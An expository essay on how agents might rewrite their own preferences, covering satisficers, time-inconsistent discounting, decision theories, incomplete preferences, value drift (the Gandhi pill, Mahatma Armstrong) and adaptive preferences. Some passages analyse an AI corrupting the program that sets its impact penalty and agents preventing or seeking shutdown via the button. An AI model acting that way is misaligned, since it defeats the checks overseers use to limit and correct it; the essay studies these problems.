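A satisficer with a utility threshold of 10 may become a maximiser as long as the maximiser would also reach that threshold. Armstrong (2011) argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that this is often the easiest option too. A maximiser does at least as well as a satisficer by the same utility function, so a satisficer with a complicated task can become a maximiser and leave the task to its successor.

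A commenter supplied a case in which a satisficer can reach its threshold only by becoming a maximiser. Sally wants an expected 9 paperclips and is about to go on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, but she gets 10 if she refuses. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so she can expect only 8.5. As a maximiser she would refuse the 9 and get 10, which raises the expected number to 9. She therefore rewrites herself as a maximiser before the toss. Another commenter pointed out that she wouldn't have to if she chose her whole strategy in advance, since only the maximiser's strategy of refusing the 9 reaches her threshold.

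Others objected that a satisficer whose expected utility is already above the threshold has no reason to change. Some thought Armstrong had defined satisficers badly. On their definition, a satisficer maximises a utility function that stops rising at a certain point, such as the number of paperclips up to 9. Agents that fit the two definitions can make very different choices. A gamble with one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, and otherwise none, produces 10 paperclips on average, so Armstrong's satisficer would accept it. The agent with a ceiling counts no more than 9 of them, so it values the gamble at almost nothing. That agent is already an expected utility maximiser, so the goal-preservation theorem gives it a reason to keep its ceiling. Armstrong and one of his critics eventually agreed that they disagreed only about what "satisficer" means.

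For Armstrong's kind of satisficer, the update rule returns a set of acceptable successors instead of one. The set includes anything that delivers 10 paperclips and then pursues some unrelated goal. If one in ten of the acceptable successors is a maximiser and the satisficer picks at random, it has about a 12 per cent chance of not having become a maximiser after twenty rewrites. A maximiser doesn't change back into a satisficer, so given enough rewrites the satisficer will almost certainly become a maximiser, but its goal could be nearly anything.

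An agent with a built-in penalty may also change itself. One proposal for a safer AI gives it the utility *u* − *R*, where *u* measures success at its task and *R* is a penalty for large effects on the world. *Consistent Plato* (Armstrong, 2015) examines a version in which the penalty depends on what a hypothetical, more powerful AI would estimate from certain observations. Suppose a plan is worth 50 by *u* and carries a penalty of 45, for a total of 5. If the agent can corrupt the estimating program so that the penalty falls to 1, the same plan is worth 49. The agent would then behave almost like a plain maximiser of *u*.

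Protecting the program might not be enough, because the agent doesn't run it and can only predict its output. The agent could improve all its other predictions but not that one, and so learn to get around its own penalty. Armstrong suggested defining the penalty by an ideal calculation that the agent can approximate but never alter. The agent would then want more accurate estimates of the true penalty and would gain nothing from estimates that were merely lower.

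### When the day of the rewrite matters

Some agents have a consistent ranking at every moment, but the ranking changes as time passes. Armstrong listed time-dependent preferences among the likely sources of instability, reasoning that agents with odd preferences may survive less well. For example, an agent might divide the value of every reward by one plus the number of days it must wait. Suppose it can have 10 units on day 10 or 16 units on day 11. On day 0 these are worth 10/11, or 0.91, and 16/12, or 1.33, so the agent prefers the larger reward. On day 10 they are worth 10 and 8, so it prefers the smaller one. Someone could charge it a fee on day 0 to switch to the larger reward and another on day 10 to switch back.

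On day 0 the agent can predict this reversal. It would choose a successor that permanently uses the day-0 weights, dividing anything due on day 10 by 11 and anything due on day 11 by 12, whatever the date. On day 10 that successor still compares 0.91 with 1.33, so it waits for the larger reward. Its weights no longer shift, so it is at a fixed point. But an agent with the same formula that could first rewrite itself on day 10 would freeze the day-10 weights and take the smaller reward. The two agents started with the same way of valuing the future but end with different preferences because they rewrote themselves on different days. An agent that discounted by the same percentage for each day of delay would have no such reason to rewrite itself, because its ranking would never reverse as time passed.

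The way an agent makes decisions can have the same effect. A *causal decision theorist* picks the action whose effects it expects to be best. It does badly in Newcomb's problem, where a reliable predictor examines the agent and then sets out two boxes. The open box holds $1,000. The closed box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. By the time the agent chooses, it can't change the contents, so it takes both boxes. The predictor has foreseen this and left the closed box empty, so the agent gets only $1,000.

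Now suppose the predictor will examine the agent tomorrow, and the agent can rewrite itself today. Becoming an agent that leaves the open box behind will *cause* the predictor to fill the closed one, so a causal decision theorist approves of the change. If the predictor examined the agent yesterday, the rewrite can't affect what is in the closed box, and the agent wants its successor to take both boxes. It therefore builds a successor that leaves the open box behind only if the predictor's examination comes after the rewrite. A causal decision theorist that expects such problems will approve only of successors that are not causal decision theorists.

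Yudkowsky calls this successor "son of CDT". He says it seems to be reflectively consistent, as does updateless decision theory, which follows the policy that would have looked best before the agent learned anything about its situation. An updateless agent would leave the open box behind in both cases. An AI that starts as a causal decision theorist therefore improves itself up to a point and stops, without becoming updateless. Yudkowsky would expect an AI that has trouble understanding general relativity to correct that fault as it became more capable, but he would not expect it to correct a decision theory that merely looks bad to people. The agent in Newcomb's problem wants money throughout, so strictly speaking it has changed how it chooses but kept its preferences.

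Yudkowsky's article treats an agent's starting design as decisive. A commenter on the article thought designers wouldn't need to choose the right decision theory at the start. They could instead build a system that adopts whatever decision theory people would endorse after careful thought, so the endpoint would depend on human judgement.

### Gaps in a ranking

Armstrong called completeness trivial, but several writers have since argued that agents can do without it. An agent violates the axiom when its ranking has a gap. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley gives the example of someone choosing between careers as an accountant and a clown. She has no preference between them, and adding a dollar to either salary doesn't give her one. If she were merely indifferent, as most people are between two envelopes that each hold three dollar bills, an extra dollar would make her prefer the option it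 was added to.

An agent with a gap can also lose money. Suppose it holds A and has a gap between A and B that remains when A comes with a small fee. It may swap A for B, and later swap B for A with the fee. Neither swap goes against its preferences, yet it has paid to end up with A, which it already had. This trap is weaker than the dean's, because the agent might just as well stop at B, and then the exploiter gets nothing. Gustafsson nevertheless concludes that the first swap is irrational. He uses this to argue for completeness, and he finds the argument compelling.

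The usual reply is that the agent needs only one extra rule, which is never to accept anything it ranks below an option it has already given up. After swapping A for B, it would refuse A with the fee, and the gap in its ranking would remain. Sami Petersen has formally defended a similar rule. Gustafsson rejects such rules because they make the agent care about a sunk cost. Once A is gone, he argues, the agent's having been able to keep it is no reason to turn down anything now. *There are no coherence theorems* argues that money-pump arguments are not mathematical proofs, and that the one for completeness relies on an assumption that is probably false.

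An agent that can modify itself may not need to settle whether following the rule is rational at the moment of the second swap. Before any trading starts, it prefers keeping A to ending up with A after paying a fee, so it has a reason to build a successor that will never pay the fee. Adding the rule or completing the ranking would each achieve this, so the threat of exploitation gives the agent a reason to change itself but doesn't force it to complete its ranking.

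Wentworth and Lorell, in *Why not subagents*, argue that agents with incomplete preferences will complete them because they otherwise miss gains. They treat the agent as a committee of two members, each with its own utility function and a veto over every trade. Suppose the agent holds A, and one member vetoes a swap for B. If the agent had accepted B, someone would later have offered to exchange it for an improved version of A, which both members prefer to A. Both would therefore gain by agreeing in advance to allow the two swaps, and the agent would then behave as if B ranked between A and improved A. If the agent had instead started with B and could have traded through A to an improved version of B, the agreement would have placed A between B and improved B. How the agent completes its preferences would therefore depend on which trades it expects.

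A reply objects that the post considers only one way of deciding with incomplete preferences, a veto by members who look at each trade in isolation. An agent that looks ahead can plan to accept both swaps and get the improved A without changing its preferences. An agent that can't look ahead doesn't know what it missed, so it sees no reason to change. The argument for completion works best in a mixed case, where a designer with foresight chooses the preferences of an agent that lacks it. Training may be such a case, but an agent that rewrites itself with full knowledge of the consequences is not.

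Thornley wants the gaps to last because he would like to build agents that do useful work without interfering with a button that shuts them down. Suppose such an agent prefers a long run in which it makes $2 to a long run in which it makes $1. If its preferences are complete, it can be indifferent between a short run that ends in an early shutdown and at most one of these long runs. If it is indifferent between the short run and the $1 run, it must prefer the $2 run to the short one, which may give it a reason to keep people away from the button. If it is indifferent between the short run and the $2 run, it must prefer the short run to the $1 run, which may give it a reason to get itself shut down.

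Thornley proposes training agents to have a gap between any two runs of different lengths. He argues that these agents won't give up anything to shift the odds between early and late shutdown, and that people can make sure interference always requires some sacrifice. By the same reasoning, such an agent wouldn't give up anything to build a successor that guards the shutdown button. It is less clear whether the agent would avoid building one if doing so required no sacrifice. Thornley's requirement is also narrower than other writers' definitions of corrigibility, which cover how an agent behaves as it modifies itself and creates new agents.

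### Preferences meant for others to see

Shulman's paperclip agent gained by visibly adopting a taste for retribution, although its preferences were already consistent. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue more generally that a highly capable AI might modify its utility function to become better at cooperating, bargaining, making promises and threats, and resisting blackmail. An agent that rewrites its preferences does two things that economists study as sources of the same advantage. It visibly limits its later choices, as players do in commitment games, and it hands the decision to an agent with different preferences, as players do in delegation games.

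Two sellers each decide how many units to bring to market. Every unit earns 12 minus the total number on sale. If both care only about profit, each brings 4 units and earns 16, and neither could gain by changing its own number. Now suppose one of them can rewrite itself, in full view of the other, to value each unit it sells at some premium on top of the profit. With a premium of 3, it will bring 6 units. Its rival sees this and does best by cutting back to 3. The first seller then earns 18, the most it can achieve by any rewrite, so a seller that cares only about profit has a reason to make itself care about sales as well.

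The successor also gains, by its own standards, from a larger premium, because its rival still reads its preferences and the successor now cares about sales as well as profit. If each new version picks the premium that serves it best, the sequence runs as follows.

| Premium per unit | Seller's units | Rival's units | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| 7.5 | 9 | 1.5 | 13.5 |
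| 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The seller with a premium of 12 does not want to change further. It has driven out its rival and makes no profit, though it approved of every step. The original seller would have made the first rewrite only if it expected to stop there. If it had foreseen the whole sequence, it would have left itself unchanged or found a way to stop its successor from rewriting itself again.

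When both sellers can rewrite themselves once, simultaneously, each adopts a premium of 2.4 and earns 11.52, less than the 16 each would have earned if neither had changed. Miller and colleagues suggest that AIs in highly competitive environments might converge on nearly the same utility function, the one that best influences other agents. They think this conflicts with the view that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, because an AI's intelligence would affect which modifications it made. The two sellers end up with the same preferences, but they also started with the same ones, so their case is weak evidence that agents with different preferences would converge.

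All of this depends on others seeing the agent's real preferences, because an agent that could convincingly fake a change in what it wants would have no reason to make the change. A seller that could display a premium of 3 while privately wanting only profit would deter its rival just as well, and could then bring however many units earned it the most. A rival that suspected this would ignore the display.

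## Wanting different wants, and drift by approved steps

The sellers and paperclip makers changed their preferences to get more of something they already wanted. People also want to change a preference because they dislike having it. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that this separates persons from other creatures. Many animals have desires, but he thought only humans also want to have different ones.

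Frankfurt compared drug addicts who differ in their attitude to their own addiction. An unwilling addict craves the drug but wants not to act on the craving. A willing addict is content with his craving and, according to the summary in *Frankfurt's Theory*, would do whatever was necessary to get it back if he lost it. A "wanton" addict has cravings but doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. If they could change their own desires, the unwilling addict would weaken his craving or remove it. The willing addict would leave his alone and undo any change anyone else made to it. The wanton would change his desires only if that helped him get something else he wanted, as Shulman's paperclip agent did.

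An unwilling addict wants not to act on his craving, but the philosopher P. S. Greenspan warns that this may or may not amount to wanting not to have it. A smoker who only wants not to act on her craving could give her cigarettes to a friend, while one who wants to stop craving them needs her preferences changed. Frankfurt imagined a doctor who actually wants to feel an addict's craving, so that he can understand his patients, but doesn't want to act on it.

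In the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989), David Lewis defined valuing a thing as desiring to desire it. People can therefore value what they don't yet want. He counted a thing as a value just when we would tend to value it under ideal conditions, meaning that we could imagine it as fully and vividly as possible. Michael Smith's paper in the same symposium discusses people who are so tired or despairing that they no longer desire what they can still see is good. Someone in that state who could choose her desires would have a reason to choose the missing one.

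Lewis's account suggests that self-modification would naturally stop when an agent desires exactly what it desires to desire. But modifying itself can also change the agent's second-order desires, so by the time it reaches its old ideal, it may have a new one.

### A consistent agent that wants to change

The goal-preservation theorem doesn't apply to an agent with second-order preferences, which can be consistent and still want to change. Suppose the agent with a weight of *a* on other people's welfare would like that weight to be 0.4. When it considers a successor with weight *b*, it counts a loss of (*b* − *a*)² because the successor will make choices it disagrees with, and a loss of (*b* − 0.4)² because the successor will differ from its ideal. The sum is smallest when *b* is halfway between *a* and 0.4, which gives the halving rule, next(*a*) = 0.2 + 0.5*a*.

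An agent at 0.9 would score its options like this:

| Successor's weight | Loss from disagreement | Loss from missing the ideal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (no change) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.65 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.125 |
| 0.525 | 0.141 | 0.016 | 0.156 |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

The first agent wants to move from 0.9 to 0.65 and stay there. But its successor moves on to 0.525, because it measures disagreement from 0.65 rather than 0.9. The process converges on 0.4, which the first agent considers exactly as bad as staying at 0.9.

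This agent is *short-sighted*, meaning it judges only the next step. A *foresighted* agent uses its current preferences to judge the whole path that a step leads to. If the agent at 0.9 were foresighted and cared only about where the path ended, it would gain nothing by starting, unless it could make its successor stop at 0.65.

### Gandhi and the pill

In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), the writer Scott Alexander described a path with a much worse end. Someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He refuses, because he is a pacifist and knows that people would die. Someone then offers him $1 million to take a pill that would make him only 1 per cent less reluctant to kill. He accepts, because he would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone, and the money might save lives if he gave it to charity. He then gets the same offer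 again and again.

Alexander supposes that the original Gandhi might decide to take five pills and stop, because 95 per cent of his reluctance to kill is the least that would make him certain to keep pursuing his pacifist ideals. But the 95 per cent Gandhi then decides whether to take a sixth pill, and he cares a little less about pacifism and doesn't think 90 per cent would be a disaster. If every Gandhi is comfortable with a successor five points less reluctant to kill, each will take five more pills, planning to stop there, until one of them kills everyone he meets.

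Gandhi has no second-order preference for being less of a pacifist, and takes each pill for the money. To see where he would stop, suppose, with invented numbers, that every Gandhi thinks the $1 million for a pill does 9.5 units of good, and that a successor *k* points less reluctant than himself does *k*² units of harm. One pill is then worth 9.5 − 1 = 8.5 to him. Five are worth 47.5 − 25 = 22.5, the most he can get. Ten are worth −5, and all hundred −9,050.

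| How Gandhi decides | Pills taken | Worth to the original Gandhi |
|---|---|---|
| Judges one pill at a time | 100 | −9,050 |
| Plans to take five, but can't bind his successors | 100 | −9,050 |
| Foresees what his successors will do | 0 | 0 |
| Foresees it, and can bind them | 5 | 22.5 |

The foresighted Gandhi has to work backwards, because his successors are foresighted too. A Gandhi with 9 points of reluctance left can expect to go all the way to zero if he starts. Nine pills are worth 4.5 to him, so he starts. A Gandhi with 10 points left would lose 5 by going to zero, so he refuses. The Gandhis just above him can therefore safely stop at 10. One with 19 points takes nine pills and ends there, while one with 20 refuses because he would take ten pills before stopping. The pattern repeats every ten points. The original Gandhi, at 100, refuses the first pill because he would end at 90,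 but a Gandhi who started at 99 would go down to 90 and stay there. In this example, foresight produces a series of fixed points, and a small difference at the start can decide whether an agent moves at all.

Alexander thought it would be odd for Gandhi to refuse the first pill, since the million dollars is nearly free. He recommended a "Schelling fence", an arbitrary line that Gandhi commits in advance not to cross. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills. If he didn't trust his oath, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he took a sixth. The possessions would have to be worth more to the 95 per cent Gandhi than the further pills. The pills would also weaken the fence if they made him careless about property and promises as well as more willing to kill. He has to build the fence early, because the 95 per cent Gandhi would rather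 put his own at 90.

Alexander found the same pattern when playing a computer game in the evening. He means to stop at midnight, but at midnight ten more minutes of play seem worth more than ten minutes of sleep. He makes the same judgment at 12:10, and he is still playing at sunrise. Time changes his preferences just as the pills change Gandhi's. A round number such as midnight makes a good fence because he can tell himself that if he ignores it, he will probably play all night.

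### Mahatma Armstrong

Nobody pays the agent in *Mahatma Armstrong* (2013) to change. Armstrong wrote it as an objection to Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on idealised human wishes. He imagined a series of future selves, each of whom chooses the next:

1. Armstrong 1 wants to care more about other people.
2. Armstrong 2 makes himself perfectly altruistic towards humans and begins to care more about animals.
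3. Armstrong 3 can't see why humans should matter more than animals, so he cares equally about all sentient creatures.
4. Armstrong 4 finds the boundary of sentience unclear and arbitrary, so he includes all living things.
5. Armstrong 5 has the same trouble with the boundary of life, because of cases such as viruses. He decides to value everything worthwhile, including art and beauty.
6. Armstrong 6 reflects that anything may be beautiful to the right observer, and makes himself value everything.
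7. Armstrong 7 is upset that animals eat one another and destroy valuable rocks. He decides to try to destroy all life and keep the remaining objects in a world where nothing changes.

Armstrong claimed only that something like this could happen, and he wanted his initial values to prevail if later ones conflicted badly with them. He didn't favor Armstrong 7's values for having grown out of his own, since under torture he could probably come to accept any values. He considered the objection that, unlike torture, the path to Armstrong 7 is one he would want to follow, but answered that he would have to change it now that he knew where it ended. He wasn't sure whether to give up on becoming more altruistic, altering his own motives, or learning more, all of which sounded good to him.

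Several commenters found mistakes in the steps. One said that to "value all worthwhile things" is circular, and that a more intelligent successor should notice this. Others pointed out that things can be sentient to different degrees, so a blurred boundary is no reason to care about everything equally. Another observed that the later Armstrongs keep adding to the list of "others" without asking why anything belongs on it. If Armstrong 1 cared about others because they can feel pleasure and pain, he would include the higher animals and stop before viruses and rocks. Armstrong replied to one critic of the last step that readers could substitute their own example of drift. That is fair, but the point about pleasure and pain applies to other examples too. An agent that has a reason for wanting to change may run out of reasons to continue, as the agent with an ideal of 0.4 does, while an agent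 that just wants more of some quality than it has now will still want more after every step.

One commenter proposed that an AI should treat any change to a person's values as an ordinary action, and judge it by all the later changes it would lead to. A foresighted Armstrong 1 would then never take the first step towards Armstrong 7. The commenter saw that this leaves no room for growth. For example, a committed racist would reject the values he would reach with more evidence and fewer biases. The commenter suggested allowing two or three steps, with the option of raising the limit later if the changed agent approved. But the limit itself could then drift, because agents whose values had already changed would decide whether to raise it.

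Another commenter compared Armstrong 1 to an eighteenth-century white man who refuses to give black people rights because women might be next. This man is foresighted, but false beliefs make him dread the wrong things. The commenter concluded that Armstrong 1 should have no vote on the final values until he has gone through all the arguments. That would be right if every step came from learning something, because a man who refuses to learn may fail to get what he already wants, like Fred asking for the wrong box. But he loses nothing by refusing a step that changes his wants without teaching him anything.

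It may be impossible to tell which kind a step is without taking it. A commenter imagined a user who shows the seven stages to a young AI as an example of what to avoid. The AI asks which step it should have forbidden first. The user isn't clever enough to say, so he asks the AI to make him a little smarter. The AI agrees, and asks him for a general rule about which upgrades are safe.

### The cost of being replaced

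Armstrong later suggested a way to measure how far apart two utility functions are, in the discussion under his post *Values determined by "stopping" properties*. For utility functions *U* and *V*, it is

d(*U*, *V*) = E*ᵤ*(*U*) − E*ᵥ*(*U*).

The first term is the expected amount of *U* when a *U*-maximiser is in charge, and the second is the expected amount when a *V*-maximiser is in charge. The difference is the expected loss of *U* from replacing the first agent with the second.

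The loss can be different in the other direction. Suppose a machine can make 100 paperclips or 110 staples in a day. One agent values only paperclips, and the other values paperclips and staples equally. The first makes 100 paperclips and the second makes 110 staples. If the second agent replaces the first, the first loses everything it values, 100 out of 100. If the first replaces the second, the second loses only 10 out of 110, because it values the 100 paperclips as much as 100 staples.

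Armstrong also noted that the measure doesn't obey the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The harm from many small steps can therefore add up to far less than the harm measured directly from start to finish. The *k*² units of harm in the Gandhi example behave this way. Each pill does 1 unit of harm by the standards of the man who takes it, so the total over a hundred pills is 100. The original Gandhi, comparing himself directly with the last, would get 10,000. With two hundred half-strength pills, each step would do 0.25 units of harm and the sum would be only 50, while the direct comparison would still give 10,000.

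An agent loses so little from small changes here because it already makes the choices it likes best. A successor with slightly different preferences makes slightly different choices, and alternatives close to the best choice are almost as good. Halving the size of a change cuts the loss to a quarter. The staple machine is an exception, because a tiny change in how much an agent values staples could switch production from all paperclips to all staples.

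The measure also depends on the world the agents are in. If the machine could make only 90 staples a day, both agents would make paperclips, and replacing either would lose nothing. One commenter raised this problem for any measure that compares the choices two sets of values lead to, since those choices depend on how much of one thing must be given up to get another.

### Stopping conditions that ignore the start

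Most people agree that human values are incomplete and that experience changes them. Armstrong concluded that nobody can simply aim at "current human values" and that some process has to extrapolate them. He objected that the results of many such processes depend mainly on when they stop. One might stop when people have become lotus-eaters, too contented to want anything else. Another might stop when a person answers a question, even if the AI asking it manipulated the answer.

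Armstrong calls a stopping condition *local* if it depends only on the final situation, not on where the process started or how it got there. The usual test for a fixed point, that the agent doesn't want to change further, is local, and Armstrong 7 may well pass it.

To show how far such a process can go, he described two players who each start with a high number and take turns changing it until neither wants to change it again. *Nash equilibriums can be arbitrarily bad* gives exact payoffs for a game of this type. Each player names an amount between £0 and £1,000,000, in pounds and pence. Both receive the lower of the two amounts. If the amounts differ, whoever named the higher one pays the other 2 pence.

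Suppose both start at £1,000,000 and take turns, and each thinks only about the next move.

| Move | Lower amount | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | £1,000,000.00 | £1,000,000.00 | £1,000,000.00 |
| First player drops 1p | £999,999.99 | £1,000,000.01 | £999,999.97 |
| Second player undercuts by 1p | £999,999.98 | £999,999.96 | £1,000,000.00 |
| First player undercuts by 1p | £999,999.97 | £999,999.99 | £999,999.95 |

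After the first move, each undercut earns the player who makes it 3 pence and costs the other 5. About a hundred million moves later, both players are at £0.00, the only pair of amounts at which neither can gain by changing. They would have ended there even if they had started at £1 billion, so there is no limit to how much they could lose.

The game is only an analogy for a single agent that rewrites itself, since the players' preferences never change and the players drift because they are competing. The comparison is also limited because the agent with an ideal of 0.4 uses a local stopping condition too, and it never goes past 0.4. A local condition sets no limit of its own, so any limit has to come from the update rule. Armstrong's warning therefore matters most when nobody knows the update rule, as with a process meant to work out what humanity would want.

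He proposed a penalty for moving too far from the starting values. He thought this could work even though nobody can define those values exactly. An agent that wants only paperclips is clearly very far from human values and one that wants only money is quite far, while a future in which recognisable humans do recognisably human things is much closer. In the Gandhi example, this would mean measuring harm from the original Gandhi's level. The fifth pill would then add 9 units of harm and the sixth 11. Even a Gandhi who judged one pill at a time would take the fifth for 9.5 units of good and refuse the sixth. He would need no oath, as long as the pills didn't change the level he measured from.

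Armstrong's second proposal was to stop any agent involved in the process from steering it. An agent that is still learning its values has a motive to interfere, like the tea-serving assistant that would switch off its own learning. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) gives an example of an "indifferent" agent without this motive. Armstrong regarded preventing steering as a partial remedy, because the process then becomes a random walk. A hundred one-unit steps typically take an agent about 10 units from its start if their directions are random, compared with 100 units if they all go the same way. Drifting 100 units would typically take ten thousand random steps, but there is no limit to how far the agent can drift.

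He was more doubtful about restricting the methods an AI may use, such as forbidding it to coerce people or allowing it only relaxed conversation. Defining "coercion" and "relaxed conversation" would already require progress on the original problem. The restrictions might also be too weak, because a very powerful AI might be able to change people's core values by talking to them, even though people can't easily do this to one another. One commenter suggested looking instead for answers that stay the same however the AI asks its questions. Armstrong replied that human values are contradictory, especially values about values.

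### Whether distant values are bad ones

Kaj Sotala objected that values can move a long way without getting worse. If a person's values have a hundred dimensions and she cares about keeping only ten fixed, the other ninety could drift any distance. He said he valued nature, literature, sex, democracy, the rule of law and the human species, but wouldn't mind if his descendants replaced them all with something he couldn't understand, as long as those descendants were happy and didn't suffer much.

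Armstrong asked in what sense Sotala really held these values. Sotala said he wanted such things for himself and didn't need others to want them. Armstrong replied that descendants without them then wouldn't be far from his values. Sotala answered that this depended on how distance is measured. If it were just a count of the values two people don't share, adding more such values could make the distance as large as one liked. Armstrong then proposed the replacement cost as the measure. This answers most of Sotala's objection, because a change in something the original agent doesn't care about has a replacement cost of zero. It also changes what Armstrong's warning means. By this measure, values are distant only if they lead to results the original agent would dislike, so a process that can go any distance can end arbitrarily badly by that agent's standards.

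Another commenter defended moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Armstrong had said he distrusted some forms of it, because whatever counts as discovering the moral truth becomes one more local stopping condition. The commenter replied that people object to becoming lotus-eaters because they don't want to live like that, not because such a future is stable, and that they would object just as much to a future that kept switching between that life and some other bad one. The commenter added that many people do want to reach the moral truth, even if it is far from what they believe now.

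Armstrong answered that if the destination is good, people should be able to tell now that it is at least acceptable, perhaps with some oddities. He argued that a realist who is confident the destination is good should be willing to add a tie to present values, since the tie would change little if the realist is right and would help otherwise. Some realists expect the true morality to horrify us, and Armstrong was not keen to head for an unknown place expecting it to be awful. He admitted that he understood only a small part of moral realism.

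The commenter is right that stability isn't the problem, but Armstrong's argument needs only the weaker claim that stability doesn't guarantee quality. His offer to add a tie to existing values is less generous than it sounds, because if the moral truth is far from what people now believe, the tie will keep them away from it. For example, a slave owner in 1750 who accepted a penalty for moving far from his existing values would have had one more reason to keep his slaves.

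## States of satisfaction that end the wish to change

A monk at peace and an addict with a lifetime's supply of his drug may both leave their preferences exactly as they are, because nothing in either of them asks for more. Since the absence of a wish to change doesn't show which of them has ended well, it helps to ask three further questions about any state of this kind:

1. Would the earlier self have accepted it, knowing what it would be like?
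2. Would new information disturb it?
3. Would the agent defend it against someone who tried to change it?

Asking the earlier self about the state links it to where the agent started, which a local stopping condition does not do. The question about information helps to show whether the agent's contentment depends on a mistake. Whether the agent would defend the state matters to anyone who may later want to correct a mistake.

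### Satisfaction as an absence

Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires led to a regress. An addict who wants not to act on his craving may have doubts about that want too, and then doubts about the doubts. If every desire needs a higher one to approve it, he will never finish making up his mind. In *The Faintest Passion* (1992), Frankfurt ended the regress with *satisfaction*, meaning the absence of any tendency to alter one's condition. Because satisfaction is an absence, it needs no further desire to approve it. A satisfied person has no interest in making changes, and he doesn't have to believe that his condition is good or resolve to keep it.

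A person is *wholehearted*, in Frankfurt's sense, when he is satisfied with the desires he has sided with, even if he has others that conflict with them. The unwilling addict can be wholehearted in opposing his craving while he still feels it. But he is not at a fixed point, because he would delete the craving if he could. He would be at a fixed point only if he were satisfied with all his desires.

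Frankfurt held that a satisfied person may know he could be better off, and may willingly accept a change if one comes along, but doesn't find the possibility important enough to pursue. This was his answer to the worry that taking no interest in improving one's condition is complacent. Someone who likes her job, for example, can know that better ones exist without looking for them. Frankfurt also required that satisfaction arise by itself from the person's understanding of his own state of mind. This excludes satisfaction that he has contrived and the contentment of a creature that never considers its own desires. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, mentions old people with dementia among those who may be unable to take any attitude to their desires. They may also have no tendency to alter their condition, so Frankfurt's definition needs the requirement of self-understanding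 to exclude them.

A satisfied person of this kind may resist change less than a utility maximiser does. The maximiser ranks changing its goals below keeping them, so it has a reason to prevent a change. The satisfied person need not rank his options this way, although some, like the willing addict, do. Learning something about himself could also end his satisfaction, because it came from what he understood. His earlier self might not have approved of his present condition, however satisfied he is with it now. An unwilling addict, for example, would be horrified to become a willing one.

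Frankfurt also claimed, as a necessary truth about people, that "we wholeheartedly desire to be wholehearted". If he was right, everyone who is ambivalent wants to change in at least one respect, and they should all be drawn to wholeheartedness, though they may settle on different desires. The blog post *A Note on Wholeheartedness* (2010) calls this puzzling, because people are used to being told to give up their ambivalence, which would be unnecessary if they all wanted to already, and some seem ambivalent about the advice. Feldman and Hazlett, in *In Defense of Ambivalence*, deny that wholeheartedness is an ideal, because ambivalence sometimes adds to a person's wellbeing. An emigrant torn between two countries, for example, might refuse a pill that would make her stop caring about one of them, in which case her ambivalence would also be a state she didn't want to change.

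### Coming to prefer what one has

Many people end up content without thinking about their desires. In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), treated this as a process that people aren't aware of, and contrasted it with deliberately training oneself to want what one can have. He also distinguished it from learning. If someone lowers the branch, a fox that rejected the grapes only because they were out of reach may want them again, but a fox that had tasted them and found them sour will not.

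The economist von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, defines the idea precisely and in a way that covers good fortune as well as bad. In his model, a person's preferences depend on what she is used to. They are *adaptive* if, whenever she prefers *y* to *x* while used to *x*, she still prefers *y* to *x* once she is used to *y*. If a Berliner with adaptive preferences would rather live in Paris, she will still prefer Paris after she has moved there and got used to it. Someone whose tastes never change also satisfies the condition.

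Two workers choosing between the same two jobs show the difference this makes.

| Worker | Ratings while in job A | Ratings while in job B | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | A 10, B 8 | A 8, B 10 | Stays in whichever job she has |
| Restless | A 8, B 10 | A 10, B 8 | Alternates between them |

The settled worker has adaptive preferences and two resting states. The restless worker does not meet the condition, because she prefers B only until she has it. Elster called such preferences counteradaptive. Her ranking is consistent on any given day, but she would pay a small fee for every move and always rate her present job at 8.

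An *improving sequence* is a series of situations in which the person, used to one, prefers the next. With two goods, the theorem states that adaptive preferences rule out improving sequences that return to where they began, provided that three conditions hold:

- Preferences are continuous, so small changes in the goods or in her habits don't reverse a strict preference.
- She always prefers more of every good.
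- Take all the combinations she likes exactly as much as a given one. If a change of habit alters that set, the old and new sets share only the given combination.

For more than two goods, the theorem also requires that if she can improve from *x* to *y* and then from *y* to *z*, some mixture of *x* and *z* can also serve as the middle step. These conditions are enough when habits lag one period behind consumption. In continuous time, the proof also requires preferences to adapt smoothly.

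An example with three options shows why the conditions matter. Someone used to A ranks B first, then A, then C. Once used to B, she ranks C first, then B, then A. Once used to C, she ranks A first, then C, then B. Her preferences are adaptive, because every move makes her surer that she was right to leave, yet she goes from A to B to C and back to A. The summary in *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* (von Weizsäcker, 2014) states a plain "if and only if", but the result holds only under conditions that exclude cases like this one.

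A second theorem goes in the opposite direction. Suppose a person's preferences are continuous, she always prefers more to less, no sequence of improvements leads back to its starting point, and what she eventually buys at given prices doesn't depend on her original tastes. Then her preferences are adaptive, and a single fixed scale ranks all combinations of goods, such that she can move from one combination to another by steps she approves of exactly when the second ranks higher.

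The settled worker stays in job A if she has to choose between whole jobs, but with such a scale she may move to job B in small steps. Suppose she can divide her five working days between the jobs. A day in job B is worth 1 more to her than a day in job A, but changing her routine subtracts the square of the number of days changed, until she gets used to it. Moving all five days from A to B at once is worth 5 − 25 = −20, so she refuses. Moving half a day is worth 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, so she accepts. After ten such steps, with time to adjust after each, she is working entirely in job B. Moving half a day back to A would be worth −0.5 − 0.25 = −0.75, so she never goes back.

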